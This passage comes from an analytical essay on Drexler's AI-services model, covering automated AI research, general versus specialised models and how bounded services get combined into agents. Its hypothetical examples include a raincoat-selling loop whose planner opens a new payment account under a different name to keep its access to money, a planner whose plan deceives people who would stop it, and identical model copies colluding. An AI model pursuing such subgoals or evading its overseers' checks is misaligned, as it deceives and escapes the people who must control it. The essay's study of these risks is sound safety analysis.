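But the loop is weak. If making a kernel 23% faster saves 1% of the training time, the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time to begin with. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5%. A company can speed up other kernels too, but each has its own limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. They expect this kind of help to produce "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

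AlphaEvolve passes the tests for a bounded service fairly easily, even though its makers describe it as a coding agent. It improves one program, as measured by one score, and people set up each run as an experiment and watch it. In the mathematical work that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes, the search itself was automatic, but experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and working out what the evaluator should reward.

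### What AI companies report about their own research

Since 2025, AI companies have used much more general systems in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same post, reported that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

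Anthropic counted this code itself, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research. Claude may write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and a company that can produce eight times as much code will probably write some it doesn't need. Writing code is also only part of research. If it took up half of a researcher's week and became instantaneous, research would only go twice as fast.

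Researchers have used surveys to estimate the effect on the work as a whole. Anthropic staff surveyed for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues, who report the figure, consider it very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People aren't very good at judging this. In 2025, METR researchers timed experienced programmers with and without AI tools and found that the tools slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has shown that people have got better at estimating their own speed.

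In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues searched the model's 81-page official documentation for this claim and found no mention of it.

### Research agents with a real question

Most tests of AI agents as researchers use tasks that can be scored, for the same reason that AlphaEvolve does. Agents have done very well on these tasks, for example beating human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. But a lot of research can't be scored until it's finished.

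The usual alternative is to submit an AI-written paper to a conference without telling the reviewers. A few such papers have been accepted, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, they found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the accepted ones.

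In a more careful test, Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams with good papers that weren't public yet, and gave an agent the central question of each paper. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and further credits for running experiments. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory and tools. Each team, having spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

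The agents did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were bad. Reviewers gave one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, and they were confident in their scores.

The failures had little to do with programming. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, then abandoned them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. As instructed, they got feedback from AI reviewing tools. The tools correctly spotted many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, and the reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents finished with more than half their money unspent.

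Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach to the question. But rejecting these papers didn't require fine judgment. To check whether the scaffold caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same ones. They plan to test newer models on more papers. Until then, the result applies only to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an important limit in a field where models change quickly.

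Evidence from Anthropic seems to point the other way. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Both results can be right, because a model could be good at picking the next step when someone shows it the situation and still fail to notice, three days into a project, that it needs to start again.

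An agent that does all the engineering but can't tell whether the answer is any good still needs a person to check it. By Amdahl's law, the step that isn't automated limits the overall speedup, so the research can go only as fast as that person can check.

### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

Fast progress doesn't show that AI is driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" that compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. It is similar to Yudkowsky's *k* for uranium, and the threshold is also 1. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very quickly while below 1 by buying more chips.

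Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out where things stand in September 2026. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without any additional people or chips if

*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1*

The return to research is the ratio *λ/β*, estimated at about 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. The remaining number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the switch had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

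They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. The estimate starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code and nobody had good evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Opus 4.8, models had gained 16 points and Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up, or 9% per point when compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of around tenfold.

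So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, but the calculation isn't very reliable. Using the estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the figure for the newest models is higher, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. On the other hand, the fourfold speed-up is probably exaggerated, and it applies to people's tasks, while people are only one of the inputs to research.

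Their model allows a second check that doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. The response of research effort to capability should equal the share of research spending used to run AI models as researchers, times a factor that they put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher factor, an AI company would have to spend half its research budget this way for the response to reach 0.15. The companies don't publish the share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It is growing very quickly, though. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase is better evidence of the trend than of the present level.

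Even a self-sustaining loop could stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the abilities that help to find better algorithms and the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the first kind. Software that optimises software might improve explosively while AI remains mediocre at jobs where success is hard to score. In Drexler's terms, the inner loop would advance faster than the applications. Political opposition could also slow the loop by blocking the data centres it needs. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

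### Whether the loop needs an agent, and whether it has one

Recursive improvement doesn't need an agent in principle. People can carry each improvement from one stage to the next, and so can simple software that runs a test and copies a file. Drexler was right about this, even if his forecasts about services turn out to be wrong. But an agent might make the process work much better. Someone has to do the work that connects the separate tasks, and a system that could take a research question from beginning to end would remove that work, which is the slowest part of the process. The big gains come from moving from 90% to 99% automation, and a collection of separate tools may have trouble getting there.

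In practice, AI companies use agents such as Claude Code and Codex every day to build AI, largely because of competition. These agents carry out long series of steps on their own, but they are only part of the process that improves AI. When Claude helps write the code for the next Claude, a separate training process produces the new model, and the old one stays as it was.

Of the earlier experiments Kirgis and colleagues list, the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the old picture of a self-improving system. It is a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, but a procedure outside the agents scores each new version on programming benchmarks and decides which ones to keep, and parts of that procedure never change. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously. Drexler had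 said that automated AI research could produce useful agents but didn't need them as components, yet AI companies now use agents as components of that research.

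## Whether general systems displace specialised services

Claude Code, Codex and AlphaEvolve all run on language models that can also translate a contract or explain a tax form. In 2019, Drexler instead expected different specialised systems to handle different tasks. Critics have argued ever since that one general system would make such a collection obsolete. If they are right, AI services could be a brief stage on the way to the unified agent that Drexler considered unnecessary.

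### The case for one big system

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose review Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, expected a single system to outperform specialised services at most tasks once someone could build it. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems, in which engineers choose the parts and build each one separately, need less computing. In *end-to-end* training, by contrast, developers give a network the raw input and a score for the final output, and training works out everything in between. Shah thought this approach had already prevailed over structured systems in computer vision and language, and was starting to do so in robotics.

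Shah later stated this more precisely. He thought that every task has some amount of data, computing and model size above which an end-to-end system does better than a structured one, and that this threshold is higher for harder tasks. Since developers have more of all three every year, end-to-end systems keep taking over tasks from structured ones, while people build new structured systems for tasks previously too hard for any AI. He expected this to continue until human-level AI and a little beyond. He also granted that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

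Richard Ngo had doubts about splitting up complex work. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each part of a system does and how the parts connect, though not to systems having parts. He argued that researchers aren't smart enough to know the best internal structure, so a system that learns its own structure will beat one they designed. Drexler's model needs each service to do a known task. Without that condition, Ngo pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the whole would be as dangerous as any other mind.

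Ngo also expected services to merge. People use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. A lawyer and an engineer, for example, both have to read, remember, plan and notice mistakes. If many services need similar faculties, it's probably cheaper to build those faculties once, in a single system. It would be cheaper still if that system could learn a new job as quickly as a person does, without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of AGI people usually worry about, rather than a service.

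In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a version of the objection with the benefit of hindsight. Drexler's report came out about a month before GPT-2, and it doesn't discuss *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation spreads slowly through the economy. (He allowed that Drexler may not have meant this.) Training from scratch every time is affordable when models are small, but extremely wasteful when a good model is very expensive to train.

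### What a shared model does to the pace

Barnett illustrated the waste with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Now suppose that $999 billion buys a general model instead, and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For *N* tasks:

*specialised systems: total cost = N × $1 trillion*

*one general model: total cost = $999 billion + N × $1 billion*

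| Tasks automated | Specialised systems | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The first task costs the same either way, but the second costs $1 trillion with specialised systems and $1 billion with the general model. Over a hundred tasks, the general model costs almost 99% less in total.

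The general model changes the pace of automation just as much. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on automation, specialised systems automate one task a year and all 100 in a century. The general model automates nothing for almost a year, then automates the first task, and the other 99 follow in about five weeks. Someone counting automated tasks would see no difference between the two cases until the end of the first year. Barnett described the general model's pattern as one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

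The example is so dramatic because adaptation is cheap. If adapting the general model cost $500 billion per task, automating 100 tasks would cost about $51 trillion and take about half a century, which is faster than before but not sudden. If the general model itself cost $50 trillion, it would pay for itself only after about 50 tasks and take 50 years to arrive, but the tasks would still be automated very quickly after that.

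The example also treats generality as something a model either has or lacks. Barnett knew this was a simplification, since GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general than GPT-3. He guessed that going from a model that can barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing for training. If developers multiplied that computing by ten every two years, this would take 10 to 20 years. Generality would then rise steeply over that period rather than in a single jump, unless automated research shortened it.

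This is consistent with what Drexler said about speed, because he didn't predict a rate, but it makes gradual automation less likely and concentration more likely. Few companies can afford the fixed cost, and Barnett thought that a developer a hundred times behind the leader would have practically no customers. Concentration is also compatible with Drexler's model. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's argument remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building.

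### Drexler's case for specialists

Drexler had heard the argument about end-to-end training before he published, and he responded by asking what such training could mean for a system that does everything. Driving and witty conversation have different inputs, outputs and standards of success, so training one undifferentiated system on both at once seemed to him a strange way to get either. He thought it more promising to train components in depth, such as a model of how people behave, and let many applications share them. Driving and conversation systems could both use that model, and sharing it would be a way to transfer learning between tasks.

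Drexler's broader argument drew on human organisations. A chemical company employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. Their knowledge overlaps very little, so they can train at the same time and work in parallel, and whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of it. He thought the same would hold for machines, because it follows from how knowledge is organised and not just from the limits of human brains. If a developer used one opaque network to do all the company's work, the network would have to reproduce this division of labour internally, where nobody could see it.

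Drexler gave the example of a 2017 translation system with thousands of small networks, called "experts", and a managing component that passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. This design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. The experts developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them, and these were often peculiar mixtures of grammar and meaning. Drexler took this as evidence that even a seemingly indivisible task leads to specialisation. He was right, but the example supports Ngo's view at least as well, because no engineer would have chosen those specialities and the researchers trained all the experts together as one system. The example shows that good systems have parts, but not that people can understand those parts, test them separately or replace them.

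Drexler also had a proposal for how a collection of narrow systems could look like one general system from outside. Each task and each service gets a position in the same abstract space, represented by a long list of numbers, or *vector*. Training arranges the vectors so that a service lies close to the tasks it is good at. One common measure of closeness is

*similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)*

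where *t* is the vector for the task and *s* the vector for the service. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction. It is usually close to 0 for unrelated pairs, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. The system sends each new task to the closest service. This was already practical in 2018, when an algorithm could pick the 100 nearest entries out of more than ten million within milliseconds.

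Drexler compared the services to tiles that cover a floor. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a second layer of systems trains a new service to handle it. If that fails, the task goes to a broader layer that does AI research and uses more resources. The collection can therefore cover every task even if each service is narrow.

Drexler's proposal explains how many narrow services could add up to general intelligence, but it gives no reason to prefer them to a single broad system. A foundation model covers a large part of the range of tasks from the start. One part of Drexler's report has therefore aged badly. He wrote that it was difficult even to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across the full range of human knowledge, and he cited the trouble researchers had in training one network to play several similar games.

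Drexler and Shah continued the argument by email, where they disagreed about how tasks relate to each other. Drexler thought there were few direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so little would be gained by merging them. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, though he admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this. Language models haven't quite settled the question. Greek may contribute very little to chemistry, but both require reading, explaining and checking, and a model that does these well starts with an advantage in both subjects. Ngo's point about shared faculties can therefore hold even if the subjects themselves don't overlap.

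### Make or buy

Hanson thought economists had already studied a similar question. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he described the disagreement as one about how *lumpy* tasks are, meaning how large a bundle of tasks has to be before splitting it becomes inefficient. He compared Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalist firms to merge into a few giants.

Economists have found that a firm tends to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or if it's hard to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise it does better to buy. Smaller firms tend to be more efficient where there is no special reason to be big, and Hanson said that most scholars therefore no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. He accused people who worry about AI of ignoring this history. He also thought they were overestimating how easy it is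 to build something large without much internal structure, a typical beginner's mistake in software.

Hanson's argument applies better to the businesses that use AI than to the models. He grants that economies of scale are a standard reason for firms to be large, and Barnett's $999 billion is one such economy. A model costs the same whether it does one task or a hundred, so it makes sense to build only one. But customers don't have to merge with the company that built it. A law firm can pay a model company by the page to check contracts, which is the kind of arm's-length purchase that keeps firms small. The result could be a handful of enormous models and thousands of small businesses selling narrow services that run on them.

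This also limits Hanson's practical advice. He suggested that anyone afraid of very large AI firms should first remove other incentives to be large, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them. Those changes might help small companies compete in applications, but they wouldn't make training a leading model cheaper.

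### General and specialised models in programming contests

Programming contests are a good way to compare general and specialised systems because software can score the answers. The best-known is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual competition for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, with part marks for solving easier versions. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

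OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, was a general model that reasons at length before it answers. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with more training on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The procedure split each problem into its subtasks, had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and chose which programs to submit. The third was an early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, which had much more training and no such procedure.

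On the contest website CodeForces, which rates programmers much as chess federations rate players, o1 would have earned a rating of 1673, o1-ioi 2214 and o3 2724. At the IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the students and scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit on submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 needed only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computing. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one, which replaced much of what the engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

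Shah's argument predicts this outcome, but the comparison wasn't a fair test of specialisation. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power and on more recent data, and didn't report how o3 would have performed if specialised in the same way. Within a single generation, specialising helped, raising o1's rating by more than 500 points. At the IOI, the selection procedure alone added almost 60 points compared with choosing programs at random.

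More recent results show the same pattern. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two of NVIDIA's general models. The small one has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, while the large one has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. These are the average scores on the 2025 IOI problems for a single attempt, as a share of the maximum:

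| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Small model, general | 21.7% |
| Small model, specialised | 48.5% |
| Large model, general | 45.5% |
| Large model, specialised | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% |

After specialisation, the small model outperformed a general model about 18 times its size, which is a strong argument for specialists wherever running costs matter. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, easily beat both specialised models, and the comparison leaves out the leading closed models. The small model's skill also came largely from a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Ficek and colleagues used to write 1.2 million worked solutions for it to imitate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still did better than the small model on this test.

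The large model needed much less specialised training than the small one and still beat it on all three benchmarks. Ficek and colleagues conclude that, when size and running costs aren't the main constraint, adapting a stronger general model a little can work better than giving a weaker one a lot of extra training. This resembles Barnett's example, in which most of the value comes from the shared model and adapting it is cheap.

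People still design some of the structure, though. Ficek and colleagues wrote a procedure that submits ten varied programs, shows the model how they scored, and repeats this for five rounds. It raised the small specialist from 291 points to 468 on the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3. For the 2026 contest they built a special version of the large model and its procedure, which scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The system kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it.

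o3 made one hand-built procedure unnecessary, but about two years after the contest that procedure was built for, another hand-built procedure helped a system beat every human contestant. This fits Shah's refined view rather well. Added structure still helps on the hardest tasks AI can do, and those tasks keep getting harder. A company that wants the best system for one job today has good reason to specialise, provided it builds on a recent general model and is ready to start again when a better one comes out.

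### Does splitting the work help?

Ngo's claim that many tasks don't decompose is also testable. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same jobs to single AI agents and to teams of agents. They organised the teams in four ways: members worked independently, debated with each other, reported to a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. The agents ran on nine general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing budget equal.

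| Type of work | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis splits up well because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news, but planning doesn't. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only a third agent did any necessary work, and the messages between them took up computation that a single agent could have used for reasoning.

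Teams also usually did worse on jobs that a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, better models will leave fewer jobs worth dividing, as Shah would expect. But it's only a tendency, since teams that debated did slightly better on the office tasks even though single agents succeeded at 63% of them. The statistical model behind the finding explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of autumn 2026.

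These results support Ngo on some kinds of work and Drexler on others. They don't test Drexler's tiling proposal, because Kim and colleagues varied how the agents communicated and didn't compare narrow models with general ones. The single agent's better results on some tasks also don't support the takeover scenario's idea of a unified agent, because an agent that looks up a recipe, builds a wall and stops is doing a bounded job.

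### One model, many services

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. His new principle was "Generality facilitates specialization." A company can adapt a general model to a particular job with a little extra training or just written instructions, and the adapted version may be cheaper and more reliable at that job.

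He also conceded that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the report's argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He wrote that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed, and that someone would probably develop them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than agents with focused tasks.

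Barnett also expected specialised versions to survive, because they would cost less to run than a general model. A translation model doesn't need the breadth that an AI chief executive would. If specialising a model costs $1 million and saves one cent per job, it pays for itself after 100 million jobs. A popular translation service could reach that number, but a task that comes up twice a year would not, so people would use the general model for it.

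How many different models there will be is a separate question from whether there will be a unified agent. The company that owns a model runs copies on thousands of machines, and each copy handles separate requests. One translates a menu while another looks for a bug in a program. When the translation is finished, the run ends, and nothing carries over to the next request unless someone has written software to store it. The translation is bounded in task, resources and time, even if the same model could also plan a military campaign. A single general model could therefore do every job in the economy as millions of bounded services.

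Ngo gave good reasons why many abilities might merge into one system, but a system with many abilities doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal. Shah's argument has the same gap. End-to-end training may well produce a single network that is both the best translator and the best programmer, yet still answers one request at a time.

One critic of Barnett thought a general model was already much closer to a unified agent than this suggests. All copies of a model have the same training, so they share the same memories and more or less the same values, and they all change together when the company upgrades them. Drexler had described a varied economy of modules, but the critic saw only a few companies with one big model each. Barnett replied that copies of GPT-4 didn't plan together or coordinate to achieve long-term goals. The critic answered that companies sold GPT-4 as a service for business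 reasons and were already moving towards agents.

The critic was right about the direction, as products like Claude Code show. But identical copies don't automatically act together. A million copies working on a million unrelated requests have no common plan, and most have no information about the others. Their similarity does mean that if one copy had a dangerous long-term goal, the others probably would too. Drexler listed similarity among the conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude. He had counted on diverse systems to check each other's work, and an economy that runs on copies of one model has less of that protection.

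It also loses the protection of a service not knowing how to do harm. Drexler had hoped that developers could limit what a service could do by controlling its training and the information it received. A system trained only to translate can't break into a bank's computers, but a general model translating a menu may know how, and only its instructions, its training to refuse and its lack of access prevent it. Someone could change the instructions or the access in an afternoon, without retraining the model. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that, depending on the prompt, language models could readily play an AI with goals or propose plans for world conquest.

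General models therefore make a unified agent cheaper to build, though they aren't unified agents themselves. By the figures in Barnett's example, the agent would be one more $1 billion adaptation of a model that someone has already paid for. The developer would still have to add a scaffold and a goal that lasts beyond a single request.

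## Whether services get combined into agents

Adding a scaffold and a lasting goal to a general model takes little work, and a developer could add them to a collection of narrow services too. If people soon turned the services into a unified agent, it would hardly matter that AI research could have advanced without one. Someone might build the agent on purpose, or many connected services might start to behave like one without anyone planning it.

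### Building an agent on purpose

In the discussion of Shah's review, a critic asked why someone wouldn't deliberately build an AGI as soon as they could, either by connecting a bunch of services or by hiring services to design one. Connecting services requires only the services and some software to pass results between them. Designing an AGI requires services good enough at AI research to produce a new kind of system, and Drexler's model includes such services by definition.

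The critic was mainly worried about timing. Drexler argues that a world with time to prepare could use superintelligent services to protect itself from dangerous agents that appear later. If people can build such an agent almost as soon as the services are good enough, there is no time to prepare.

Drexler concedes that advanced services would lower the barriers to building AGI agents, and that people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to. He adds that such agents could threaten humanity's existence if nobody directs or constrains them properly. He also accepts that any truly comprehensive set of services includes the service of building AGI agents, unless someone imposes limits on it. This follows from the meaning of "comprehensive", which covers dangerous requests too.

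The critic looked through Drexler's report for reasons to expect a delay and found little. Drexler claims that AGI agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. He also points out that an AGI agent needs general abilities and must integrate them into a single autonomous, self-modifying system. The critic thought that most of Drexler's arguments showed only that an AGI agent wouldn't come before the services, not that it would come much later. Connecting a planner to a program that carries out plans, and giving that program internet access, didn't seem to him to need much integration. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

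Shah had his own reason to expect a delay. The AI techniques of 2019 produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and it was unclear how to get very long-term planning out of them. He asked where the long-term optimisation would come from if you connected several services that each had a short horizon.

### An agent made of four bounded services

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to sell 100 raincoats and has access to four services:

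- A planner takes a goal and a description of the situation, runs for up to a minute and returns up to ten steps.
- A tool-user takes one step, such as placing an advert or emailing a supplier, and carries it out in at most ten minutes with at most £20.
- A memory stores text and returns the relevant entries when another program requests them.
- An evaluator compares the sales figures with the goal and returns "met" or "not met".

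Each of these is a bounded service, and the owner now connects them one at a time.

With the planner alone, the owner gets a list of ideas and can ignore it. Once the tool-user is connected, the system carries out the steps itself. It can now do damage, for instance by advertising coats that are out of stock, but all three bounds still hold. One run costs at most £200 and takes less than two hours.

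The memory weakens the time bound because it carries information from one run to the next. Each run still starts afresh and ends on time, but the planner now receives notes on what earlier runs tried, so Tuesday's advert can prepare the way for Friday's discount.

The evaluator lets the owner leave the process altogether. The owner writes a short scaffold that fetches the notes, sends them to the planner with the goal, passes each step to the tool-user, stores the results and runs the evaluator. If the answer is "not met", the scaffold starts again. This removes the resource bound, because

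*total spending ≤ number of rounds × £200*

and nothing limits the number of rounds. If each round has a 10% chance of reaching the goal, the loop takes ten rounds on average and the average cost is at most £2,000. If nobody wants raincoats, the loop never ends, and the overall time limit has gone too.

The task is still bounded because it ends with the hundredth sale. The owner can remove this last bound just by changing "sell 100 raincoats" to "sell as many raincoats as possible", after which the evaluator can never return "met".

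| After adding | Task | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Tool-user | Holds | Holds, at £200 | Holds, at under two hours |
| Memory | Holds | Holds for each run | Fails across runs |
| Evaluator and loop | Holds, if the goal is reachable | Fails without a cap on rounds | Fails without a cap on rounds |
| Open-ended goal | Fails | Fails | Fails |

None of the four services changed. In answer to Shah's question, the long-term goal is a line of text in the scaffold, which goes into every request to the planner. The owner can restore the bounds just as easily, by stopping the loop after five rounds, capping the spending at £1,000 and deleting the notes at the end. But those bounds exist only in the scaffold, so anyone who can edit it can remove them. Someone who tested the four services separately would find them well-behaved in every row of the table.

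A loop with a small goal is already an agent by some definitions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a scheme by Bommarito and colleagues in which a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and acts on it. An agentic system also repeats this cycle and adapts to feedback. The raincoat seller would meet these conditions even with a goal of 100 coats and a £1,000 limit. The scheme is useful for classifying software, but its conditions don't cover the last row of the table, where most of the danger in the takeover scenario comes from.

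An agent that is easy to assemble may still be bad at its job, like the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Running a planner in a loop repeats its mistakes as well as its successes. This gives some support to the idea of a delay, but only until planners improve, as Drexler's model predicts they will.

### Where the dangerous subgoals are

Shah first defended the services model with a similar example. One service runs for an hour and produces a plan, and another carries out the next step of a plan in progress. Each is bounded, but together they can work on any long task. He claimed that the combination wouldn't have the subgoals Bostrom describes, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

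The critic gave the example of requesting a plan to cure cancer. The planner finishes within its hour and gains nothing from surviving longer. But its plan might still cause human extinction and include deceiving people who would try to stop it, if those steps helped achieve the goal as written. Someone in a hurry to build an agent might also have removed the requirement that people understand the plans.

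Shah admitted that he had been wrong and said that the subgoals were "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that produced it. He still thought this made the problem easier, though he found it hard to explain why. One reason is that people can read a plan before it is carried out, and can use another service to predict whether people would approve of it. In the kind of AGI agent that Drexler describes, the plans stay inside an opaque system that may resist any change to its goals.

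In the raincoat example, suppose a payment company freezes the shop's account. The planner still has to sell more coats, so one of its ten steps might be to open a new account under a different name. No one gave the system the goal of keeping its access to money, but that access helps it sell coats. An owner who reads the plan will notice that step, but if the loop runs for a thousand rounds, there would be up to 10,000 steps to read.

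So assembly leaves the dangerous reasoning where people can inspect it, if they want to and have time. The critic thought much of the safety came from these checks and had little to do with the system being made of services. Whether people would keep the checks depends on how much competition rewards removing them.

### Why a group of services need not act as one agent

Drexler called the case for treating a system of agents that each maximise their own utility as a single agent "extraordinarily weak", partly because there is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents into one. He noticed that people discussing AI safety often assumed that one can, or even must, treat such a system as a single agent. If they were right, a large enough group of intelligent services would count as an agent without anyone having to assemble one.

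A voting example shows the difficulty. A firm uses three services to choose between suppliers *x*, *y* and *z*. One service looks at price, one at delivery times and one at quality, and they rank the suppliers like this:

| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Delivery | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| Quality | *z* | *x* | *y* |

If the firm goes by majority vote, *x* beats *y*, because the price and quality services both rank it higher. *y* beats *z* by the votes of price and delivery. But *z* beats *x* by the votes of delivery and quality. A utility function for the group would need

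*U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x)*

which no set of numbers can satisfy. Each service has perfectly consistent preferences, but the group's preferences run in a circle, like those of the person choosing between tea, coffee and juice. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

Drexler also draws on game theory, which shows that rational agents can end up with one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Two services competing for the same customer may each spend heavily on adverts that cancel out, although both would do better if neither advertised. A single agent controlling both services would stop the advertising. But the rivalry may benefit the customer, and developers often set up rivalry deliberately, for instance by having one service propose a plan and another look for mistakes in it.

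Drexler's more basic objection is that someone who deals with a group can choose which member to talk to. If a client distrusts one service's answer, it can go to a competitor. Treating the group as a single agent ignores this choice. Drexler also rejects the suggestion that a loose collection of services would turn itself into an agent to pursue Bostrom's subgoals. He calls that argument "essentially circular", because only something that is already an agent would pursue a subgoal.

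I think these arguments are enough to refute the claim that a group of services must be an agent. They don't show that a given group won't act like one. In the supplier example, the firm still has to buy from somebody, so it needs a way to break the circle. It could add a coordinator that collects a score out of ten from each service and picks the highest total:

| Service | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
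| Price | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Delivery | 0 | 10 | 5 |
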